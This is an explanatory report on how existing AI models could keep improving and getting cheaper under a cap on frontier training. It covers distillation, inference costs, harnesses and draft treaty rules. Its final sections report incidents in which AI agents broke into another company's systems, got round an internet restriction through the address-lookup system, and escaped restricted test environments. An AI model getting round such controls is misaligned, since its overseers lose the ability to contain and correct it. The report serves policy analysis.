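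This kind of gain is limited by the solutions the teacher can find. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 90.0% in at least one of 64 attempts. A student that learned to produce all of those solutions on the first attempt would score about 10 points higher than R1 did in one attempt. If that student then became a teacher, it might solve new problems, and people could repeat the process as long as each round found new correct answers.

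Reinforcement learning is a similar search without a separate teacher. R1-Zero learned from its own successes, and its score rose far above where it started. Both methods need a reliable checker to supply information the teacher lacks. For writing and other open-ended work, DeepSeek used a second model to judge the answers, and found that too much training against such a judge raised R1's scores from the judge without improving its answers. A student is much less likely to exceed its teacher on these tasks.

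So the claim of a fixed ceiling is too strong for maths, programming and other work with checkable answers, where search and filtering can raise the ceiling for a while. The claim seems roughly right for most other work. Distilling a good harness into the weights is not an easy way around the ceiling, because student models fell short of teachers of the same size that used a harness. DeepSeek concluded that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

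### How far open models trail closed ones

The public can adapt only models whose weights are available. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, so there is no sign that open models were catching up.

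Measuring how far open models trail closed ones in months can make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

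The lag also depends on the task and the user's hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A model small enough for a consumer graphics card may be up to a year behind the frontier, according to an estimate from August 2025.

A model can trail the frontier and still be good enough for profitable work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If so, people could now adapt open models to a much wider range of paid work than they could in early 2025.

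If all frontier training stopped, the public could no longer get an open model as good as today's best closed one just by waiting a few months. Developers of open models could narrow the gap by distilling from closed models' answers, if the pause allowed such post-training. Closed developers could also publish their weights. Otherwise the public would have only models somewhat below the frontier, while closed developers could keep fine-tuning the best ones.

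## Why running the same model gets cheaper

A model can gain value even if nobody changes its weights or harness, because running it gets cheaper. In the earlier example, a task worth $40 became worth attempting once the cost of inference fell from $4 to $0.40. Published figures for the decline in AI prices are often much larger, but most depend on new models, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if training stopped.

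### Three prices

The price of running one model is what a million tokens from that model cost. The price of a capability is what it costs to reach a given test score with whichever model is cheapest at the time. The cost of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

cost of a completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ probability of success

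People often confuse the first two. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 about two years later. In Epoch AI's price records, the $0.07 model is Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which Google trained later, so the 280-fold drop is not a drop in the price of GPT-3.5 itself.

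If all training stopped, better serving software, newer chips and competition could still lower the price of running an existing model. The price of a given capability would fall more slowly, because its decline comes mainly from new models that do the same work with less computation. The cost of a task would fall along with token prices, and people could cut it further by using leaner harnesses or giving the task to a smaller existing model.

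### Serving many users at once

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token. With a single user, this takes much longer than the arithmetic, so memory speed limits how quickly the chip can generate tokens. When the model reads a prompt, arithmetic becomes the limit instead, because the model processes many tokens at once (AI Beat, 2026).

Take a model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. The weights fill 60 GB. A chip that reads 3.35 terabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H100, can go through them about 56 times a second:

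3,350 GB per second ÷ 60 GB ≈ 56 passes per second

With one user, each pass produces one token, and the chip generates about 201,000 tokens an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $9.95. Batching serves several users in the same pass. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to generate the next token for every user, so 32 users get 32 tokens in almost the same chip time as one, and the price falls to $0.31 per million tokens.

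Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, speeds up each pass. Software divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale for each group and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, which takes only 4 bits. The rounding changes the weights slightly but involves no training. The weights now fill about 15 GB, so the chip can read them four times as often.

| Cost per million tokens | 1 user | 32 users |
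|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | $9.95 | $0.31 |
| 4-bit weights | $2.49 | $0.08 |

The last figure is close to the minimum for this chip. Writing a token takes about 2 × 30 billion operations. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for fine-tuning, the chip can write at most about 6,700 tokens a second. That also works out to $0.08 per million tokens. Beyond that point, adding users lowers the price only if the chip also does the arithmetic at lower precision.

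Rounding a model's weights makes it cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. 3DTested reports that Nvidia converted DeepSeek-R1's weights to a compact format called NVFP4 for a speed test and claimed the model kept its accuracy, but a buyer would want to check this on their own tasks.

The example also leaves out the memory that conversations take up. A model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token it has processed, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Suppose the cache takes a quarter of a megabyte per token, which is plausible for a model of this size. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 16-bit weights leave 20 GB, enough for 32 conversations of only 2,500 tokens each. The chip also has to read the cache on every pass, which raises the price from $0.31 to about $0.41. With 4-bit weights, the conversations could be more than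 three times as long.

The calculation also assumes that the chip's memory always runs at full speed and that 32 users are always waiting. If the chip is busy only a third of the time, every price in the table triples. The example leaves out the cost of reading prompts, the provider's staff costs and its profit.

### Caching and drafting ahead

A harness resends the conversation with every call, so an agent's input adds up quickly. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 50 turns, but the harness has sent about 2.55 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples that total.

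A provider can keep the key-value cache between calls and process only the new text. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol's prices as $2.00 per million tokens for ordinary input, $2.50 for input that the provider stores for reuse, and $0.20 for input it has already stored. At these rates, the input for the 50-turn run costs $5.10 without caching and about $0.74 with it.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding agents at the list prices of the open model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and more than half of the cost. If the cached tokens had cost as much as new ones, the bill would have been about 3.4 times as high. Developers get this saving only if their harness leaves the earlier text unchanged, because a provider can't reuse its stored results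 if the beginning of the input changes.

Speculative decoding makes better use of each pass through the weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. With the right rule for accepting tokens, the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts k of them, then

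average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being accepted (a = 80%) and the small model drafts four tokens at a time (k = 4), each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens instead of one. If the small model is a twentieth of the size, drafting four tokens takes about a fifth as long as one pass of the large model, so the overall speedup is about 2.8 times.

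The gains from drafting and batching do not multiply, because both use the chip's idle arithmetic capacity. In the 16-bit example, the chip can process about 120 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights. With 32 users and four drafted tokens each, a pass contains 160 tokens, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Drafting therefore helps most when a provider serves few users per chip, for instance because those users pay for quick answers.

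### Software gains on one model and one machine

The best evidence of how much serving software alone can increase speed comes from tests that keep the model and the chips fixed. Companies submit speed results to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, twice a year. The table compares results from April 2026 with those from about six months earlier for three open models on the same Nvidia hardware.

| Model | Increase in tokens per second | Implied fall in cost per token |
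|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7 times | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | up to 1.09 times | up to 8% |

The first two figures are Nvidia's claims, reported in gentic.news' *Nvidia Claims MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with 288-GPU Blackwell Ultra Systems*. The third comes from Lambda, which rents out Nvidia chips. Because both companies sell hardware or access to it, they had a reason to tune their systems for this test, so ordinary providers may gain less.

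DeepSeek-R1 probably gained the most because engineers had the most room to improve how it runs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, and it is so large that providers spread it over many chips. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* lists the techniques behind Nvidia's gains, several of which suit large models of this kind. One spreads the experts over more chips. Another reads prompts on one set of chips and writes answers on another, so that each set can specialise. A third sends a user's next request to the machine that already holds the cache for that conversation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama probably gained less because it fits on a single chip and engineers had been tuning software for it since 2024.

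Large gains also tend to come soon after a model's release. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. By October, Nvidia reported that its B200 chip could generate 30,000 tokens a second with the model, up from 6,000, while giving each user 100 tokens a second. Nvidia attributes a tripling to speculative decoding, so the rest of the fivefold increase presumably came from other software improvements. Speculative decoding does require a small amount of new training to produce a drafting model.

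If no new models arrived, engineers could spend all their time on existing ones, and the models that nobody has tuned carefully would benefit most. But a 2.7-fold gain every six months would compound to more than 50-fold in two years, and limits on the chip's memory and arithmetic speed would stop progress long before that. A well-tuned model would probably improve by something closer to the small Llama's 9%.

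### Newer chips and thinner margins

New chips can keep lowering costs after software gains slow down. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes chips as bringing a jump in performance each year, with software adding continuous gains on top. Lambda measured up to 29% more tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b with Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips than with the same number of B200s. But the cost of a token depends on speed per dollar, so if the newer chip also rented for 29% more, tokens would cost the same as before.

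*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, running the same model with the same software would cost about half as much after two years and a sixth as much after five. These savings need no training, but they would stop if an agreement to limit AI also restricted chip design.

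The price can fall even if the cost does not, because providers may accept a thinner margin. By August 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* attributes falling token prices partly to freely available Chinese models. But if a provider charges $10 for tokens that cost it $4 to produce, competition can cut the price by at most 60%. After that, the price can fall only as fast as the cost.

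A pause in frontier training could raise or lower margins. Developers currently need income to pay for the next training run, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research finding that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Without that expense, developers could charge less. But the owner of the best closed model would no longer have to worry about a competitor releasing a better one, so it might see no reason to cut prices. Open models would be more likely to get cheaper, because any company with suitable chips can offer them.

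### What the price studies measure

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the most useful study for understanding a pause because it follows the prices of individual models. Zhu assembled 21,024 posted prices for text and code models and found that, from January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Across the whole market, the estimated price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). All of this fall came from new models, which developers introduced at prices close to those of the weaker models they replaced. The average posted price rose slightly.

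A 7% fall is surprisingly small next to software gains of 50% or more in six months. Zhu had only list prices, which may miss the discounts that large customers often negotiate. Providers may also have kept the savings as profit, or competed by launching better models instead of cutting the prices of old ones. In a pause they could no longer launch better models, so list prices might follow costs more closely than they do now.

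Other studies follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks and found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. For example, the price of matching GPT-3 on a general knowledge test fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of about 860. Only two of the drops along the way were price cuts on an existing model. GPT-3 went from $60 to $20, and Llama 2-7B went from $0.20 to $0.13. Together these cuts lowered the price by a factor of less than 5, and switching to other models lowered it by the remaining factor of about 185.

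Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from that analysis because they write many more tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 a year on GPQA Diamond's science questions and 12 on competition maths. On software issues it also fell by a factor of about 5 a year, but 13 data points were too few to rule out that the cost had stayed the same.

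They also tried to separate the causes by looking only at open models, where competition keeps margins thin, and removing the effect of cheaper chips. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they call algorithmic progress. Much of this would stop in a pause, because their definition includes better training data, distillation and more efficient model designs, all of which reach users through newly trained models.

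The newest estimate is from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, published in September 2026 by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI. They also counted the tokens each model used, and put the fall in price at 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. This assumes a user who always switches to the cheapest model for the task, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score of OpenAI's o3 on GPQA Diamond less than 18 months later, at $0.0004 per question instead of $0.30, but someone who stayed with o3 would have missed that saving.

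The decline also slows with time. On average, the cost of a new level of performance fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times, or by factors of about 75 and 5 a year. One suggested reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up, so part of the early decline would come from falling profit margins.

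*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier. Prices in the cheapest tier halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend.

| Study | What stays the same | Factor by which the price falls each year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, individual models | The model | 1.07 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Capability, averaged over the market | 1.7 |
| Du | The market tier (cheapest models) | 1.9 |
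| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cheapest models, tokens counted | 5 to 12 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Benchmark score, cheapest model, tokens counted | 13 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Benchmark score, cheapest model, price per token | 9 to 900 |

Only the first row describes price changes for a user who keeps the same model. It covers list prices during a period of rapid new releases, so it probably understates how much cheaper an existing model could become. Serving costs should fall faster than those prices, by the 30% a year from chips plus any further savings from serving software. The factors of 5 and above mostly reflect new models and would not continue without them.

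### Moving routine work to smaller models

Giving a task to a smaller existing model can also make it cheaper. Small models often fail in a harness built for a large one, but a harness adapted to the task can make up much of the difference. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this on seven kinds of routine business work, such as approving budget requests, auditing attendance records and testing websites. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for a better harness for each small model on each kind of work, and the researchers measured the results on tasks not used in the search.

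| Model and harness | Average accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard harness | 89.7% | $1.735 |
| Gemma 4 26B, standard harness | 31.4% | $0.043 |
| Gemma 4 26B, adapted harness | 80.2% | $0.071 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, adapted harness | 74.8% | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B, adapted harness | 25.0% | $0.099 |

With the adapted harnesses, Gemma reached 89% of the large model's accuracy at 4% of the cost. On budget requests, its score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly better than Gemini's. The search had given it a step-by-step procedure, removed tools it didn't need and added a check that stopped it from sending the same message twice.

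The savings disappear if mistakes are expensive. For every hundred tasks, Gemma costs about $166 less than Gemini on average, but fails about 9.5 more. So switching to Gemma saves money only if each additional failure costs less than about $17.50 to find and fix. That may be true of a stock alert, but a mistake in a payroll audit could easily cost more.

Each search cost up to $20. Yang and colleagues estimate that the savings cover this after 13 tasks on average, but they ran three searches for each combination and kept the best, so the true figure is closer to 40. For budget requests, where Gemini costs only $0.22 per task, it would take about 300 tasks.

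The method worked best when the tasks in a set all followed the same procedure. On versions of two tasks with more varied procedures, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. On website administration, Gemma reached 45.6%, compared with Gemini's 76.7%. The weakest model, Ministral, did not improve on several tasks. Gemini used its standard harness throughout, and an adapted one might have made it cheaper too.

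Switching to a smaller model changes no weights, so companies could keep doing it during a pause. But a company can save this way only about once for each kind of routine work. Once a task runs on the smallest model that can handle it, its cost falls only if that model becomes cheaper to run or someone trains a better small one.

### Why cheaper tokens may not lower spending

Lower token prices reduce a bill only if token use doesn't rise enough to offset them. Agents already use far more tokens than chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents cost much more than coding chats, even with caching. Two coding harnesses differ 40-fold in tokens per solved task, so a poor choice of harness can cancel a large price cut.

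A task can also get cheaper while the price per token rises, if the model uses far fewer tokens. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. GPT-5.2 used only 5 million to reach about the same score that December. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost almost three times as much as an o4-mini token.

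At the frontier, growth in tokens and model size has outweighed falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of an agent-based business process could rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite efficiency gains. A pause would stop part of that growth because developers would no longer release larger models, but users could still give existing models longer tasks and more attempts.

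Total spending depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists measure as the price elasticity, e. If it is the same at every price,

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e)

Suppose the price per token falls to a quarter of what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, people use twice as many tokens and spend half as much. With an elasticity of 1.2, they use about 5.3 times as many and spend about 32% more.

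There is little evidence about which case applies. Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Demand is also growing because models are improving and more companies are adopting AI, so the estimate doesn't show how much demand responds to lower prices. It does suggest that providers would currently use efficiency gains mostly to serve more requests, because they have little reason to cut prices while customers are waiting for capacity. A pause would relieve some of this shortage by freeing the chips that developers now use for training.

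Zhu found some evidence that buyers look for better value. For 56 models on the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 86% when every model counted equally and by about 95% when models were weighted by use. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, customers favoured models that offered more capability for the money, but they did not necessarily use more tokens in total.

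When users spend more after a price cut, they usually benefit, because they are paying for work that wasn't worth giving to a model before. How much new work becomes worthwhile depends on the task's other costs. Cheaper tokens would hardly affect whether to use a model for GDPval's office tasks, where an expert's review costs far more than inference. They matter much more for long agent runs that cost many dollars each and are checked by an automatic test.

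## What a training cap would allow

Most ways of improving an existing model need little or no training. But the most detailed proposal for a training cap would hold back even some improvements that involve no training, because it also has rules on research, on computer chips and on how people may run those chips.

Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, but people could keep using existing models. No government has adopted the draft, and negotiators could change any of its numbers.

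### Limits on training runs

The draft has a lower limit for post-training than for training a new model.

| Compute used in the run | Training a new model | Post-training, including all training of older models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

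The highest limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, according to Scher and colleagues, and even the small Qwen3-8B is over the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because better algorithms and data keep letting developers achieve more with the same compute.

People could keep using models that already exceed the limit. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 such models, many with public weights. According to the draft's notes, nobody could stop people from running published weights, but governments could prevent large modifications to them.

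To get approval for a run, the developer would have to submit the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, so someone who invented a better fine-tuning method during the pause couldn't use it in a run of this size until the coalition's technical body had added it to the list.

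*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online variant accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more lenient. It has no such list, and a run counts as approved if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline. Both versions allow exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

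### How much fine-tuning fits under the limits

By the 6ND rule, full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the amount of training text allowed without approval is

10²² ÷ (4.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 24 billion tokens

The ban begins at ten times as much. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller and a larger model.

| Parameters | Most tokens without approval | Most tokens with approval |
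|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| 70 billion | 24 billion | 238 billion |
| 405 billion | 4.1 billion | 41 billion |

An adapter could train on about 50% more tokens, because it needs less compute per token. Training at lower precision would not raise the limits, because the draft counts each lower-precision operation as at least one full operation.

Most of the fine-tuning described earlier would need no approval. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens uses about 4% of the free allowance. DeepSeek used at most a quarter of that allowance's amount of compute to train a 32-billion-parameter student model on R1's answers. The ban would mainly affect developers who wanted to improve a large model substantially through post-training. For a 70-billion-parameter model originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, they could add at most about 2% of the original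 compute in one run.

People could do the smaller runs on their own hardware, because the draft requires owners to move a cluster into a monitored facility, within 120 days, only if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

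### Using a harness and inventing one

The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Retrieval, tools, memory and repeated attempts also leave the parameters unchanged, so people could use them without approval.

The rules for research into better harnesses are less clear, because the two versions of the draft define restricted research differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, as defined above, which leaves harness research unrestricted. In its article on research, the version by Scher and colleagues instead restricts better methods for "training general-purpose AI systems", which also seems to leave harnesses out. But in the notes to that article, they say the ban would need to cover all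 research that might make AI more capable, including advances in inference algorithms. Elsewhere, they warn that an invention that made much better use of inference would pose a major risk to the agreement.

Some harness techniques, such as LATS's search through a tree of possible actions, could easily count as inference algorithms. A list of project files at the start of a coding task probably wouldn't. The draft also permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A harness for auditing payrolls should therefore be allowed. It is less clear whether the draft would allow an automatic search that can improve a model's harness for almost any kind of work.

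A division of the technical body would decide such cases, and could classify a line of research as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research. The head of the technical body could also move the boundary immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk.

### How chip rules would affect serving costs

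A training cap does not directly restrict running existing models, but the draft's rules on chips would keep the cost of running them higher than it could otherwise become. Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them, because more efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

Providers could still replace old chips with the best existing design, but after that their chip costs would stop falling. If costs fell at the rate estimated earlier for two years and then levelled off because no better designs arrived, by the fifth year they would be roughly three times as high as if they had kept falling.

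The United States and China could also jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year. In the draft, the cap is meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, without building up a stockpile that a country could use to break the agreement quickly. Chips for running existing models would probably be plentiful at first, because developers would no longer need them for frontier training. If demand kept growing for years, a tight cap could raise chip rental prices.

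The technical body could also restrict how chips operate. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow network cables could prevent training while allowing people to run models. This would have little effect on a small model that fits on one chip. But a very large model needs many chips working together, and slow connections could undo some of the best recent savings, which came from spreading the model's work over more chips.

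A limit on memory speed would affect small models too. In the earlier example of 32 users sharing a chip, halving the memory speed would double the cost from $0.31 to $0.62 per million tokens.

The draft also allows limits on numerical precision, which could prevent providers from using efficient low-precision arithmetic. But their stated purpose is to distinguish AI from other computing, so the limits might apply mainly to chips reserved for other work. If inspectors had no way to verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

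### Cases the draft leaves open

The training limits apply to each run, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding runs together. A company could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens, stop, and start a new run from the result. Ten such runs would take about ten weeks on 16 H100s. Together they would use 230 billion tokens, nearly the most the draft allows even with approval, but none of them would need approval. The company could then exceed that maximum with more runs.

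A regulator could reply that ten runs on the same weights count as one. The draft's broad definition of a training run would support this, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into training methods designed to evade the limits. Inspectors would probably notice repeated runs on a large cluster, but a written rule that added up all training since the agreement began would remove the ambiguity.

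Reinforcement learning is unclear because the model generates the answers it learns from. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training but does not specify whether the total includes the compute for generating those answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, the training steps alone took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (42.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

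This is just under the limit for free runs. Counting the compute used to generate and score the answers raises the total to about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would require approval. The higher figure seems to fit the draft's definition better, because generating the answers is part of the process that changes the weights.

In distillation, the teacher model's computation is usually separate from the student's training. Suppose a developer trains a new 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens generated by an old model with 100 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft would allow with approval. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If both count, the total is about two and a half times the limit for new models.

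Under the draft's definition, the teacher's share of the compute seems not to count, because writing text doesn't change any parameters. The European Commission's guidelines do count it unless the text is publicly accessible. Inspectors could still object to the plan under the draft, because they would have access to the training data and could check whether the method was on the approved list.

The table applies the draft to each channel. "Free" means that nobody has to approve the activity, although inspectors would still monitor large clusters.

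| Activity | Status | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models, with any number of attempts | Free | No training |
| Better prompts, retrieval, tools and memory | Free | The parameters stay the same |
| Research into general harness methods | Unclear | The notes mention inference algorithms |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation into an existing model, up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Below the monitored limit |
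| The same, from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Monitored | Approved techniques only |
| The same, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Possible exemptions for safe uses |
| Training a new student model, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored | Approved techniques only |
| Training a new student model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Possible exemptions for safe uses |
| Repeated runs just below a limit | Unclear | No rule for adding them together |
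| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Unclear | May count towards the total |
| A teacher's inference in distillation | Unclear | Probably does not count |
| Known serving software | Free | Chip restrictions may make it less effective |
| Research into new serving methods | Unclear | The notes mention inference algorithms |
| More chips of existing designs | Monitored | Production may be capped |
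| Design of more efficient chips | Monitored or banned | Restricted research |

### An earlier treaty and the EU's test

An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also has a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it prohibits much more above that limit. States would ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of such systems. The text makes no exception for existing models, so taken literally it would require people to give up R1, gpt-oss-120b and even Qwen3-8B. They could still build better harnesses, but only for models below the limit.

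Above 10²¹ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they were following safety regulations. The countries in the treaty would review the limits every year, and the treaty text gives new prompting techniques as one reason a dangerous system might need less compute in future. If better harnesses led the countries to lower the limit, people could lose access to models that had been legal the year before.

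The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which does not cap training, use compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider with legal duties, such as documenting the modification. The usual test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that threshold is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3.3 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. This is 14 times the compute at which Scher and colleagues' draft would ban the run. A harness adds no training compute, so building one would not make a company a provider under this test.

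### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has paused some of its own work for safety reasons, including some model uses that the draft's training cap would allow. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a separate pause in training, during which smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued.

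The September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent sent questions to a public chatbot through the system for looking up internet addresses, which could still reach the outside world. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

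That pause has ended. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company strengthened its controls. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on October 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had barred internet access. In its September report, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

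The word "internal" suggests that the pause applied to OpenAI's own use of the models, not to its customers' use. A similar restriction on everyone would remove much of what harnesses add. Coding agents, for example, could no longer read files or run tests. In the earlier HotpotQA experiment, the small model could answer almost none of the questions without a search tool.

Lawmakers have also proposed rules for running models. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Companies would therefore need a way to stop a model that became dangerous with an improved harness, though the bill would not by itself stop anyone from improving one.

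### Whether a cap should cover harnesses

The main argument for including harnesses is that they can make existing models more dangerous as well as more useful. A harness that helps a company find security flaws can also help an attacker find them. The Tribune reports that in OpenAI's tests before it resumed training, teams of agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. They could do this because they had tools for running code and sending requests.

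Harness gains could also weaken the cap. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would in effect raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least on the tasks where it helps. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3 a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of algorithmic progress. Published estimates of such gains are rough, but it would be inconsistent to restrict the research and ignore a harness with the same effect.

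The main argument against including harnesses is that a ban would be very hard to enforce. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and watch. A harness is ordinary software, and a working one can be as short as 49 lines. With 4-bit weights, a 70-billion-parameter open model takes about 35 GB of memory and fits on a single H100, so its owner could run it with any harness in private. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They also consider it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing anything dangerous.

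A broad rule would also block a lot of harmless work. Many improvements that raise scores are mundane, such as retrying failed code or giving a model the right documents. If companies needed a licence for each, the public would lose much of the value that existing models could still gain during a pause.

As a compromise, the draft has the technical body test models and watch for new prompting methods that make existing models much better. The body could then lower the training limits or restrict more research. But lower limits affect only future training. If a new harness made an existing model dangerous, the only remedy would be to restrict how people use that model, but nobody can recall weights that are already public.

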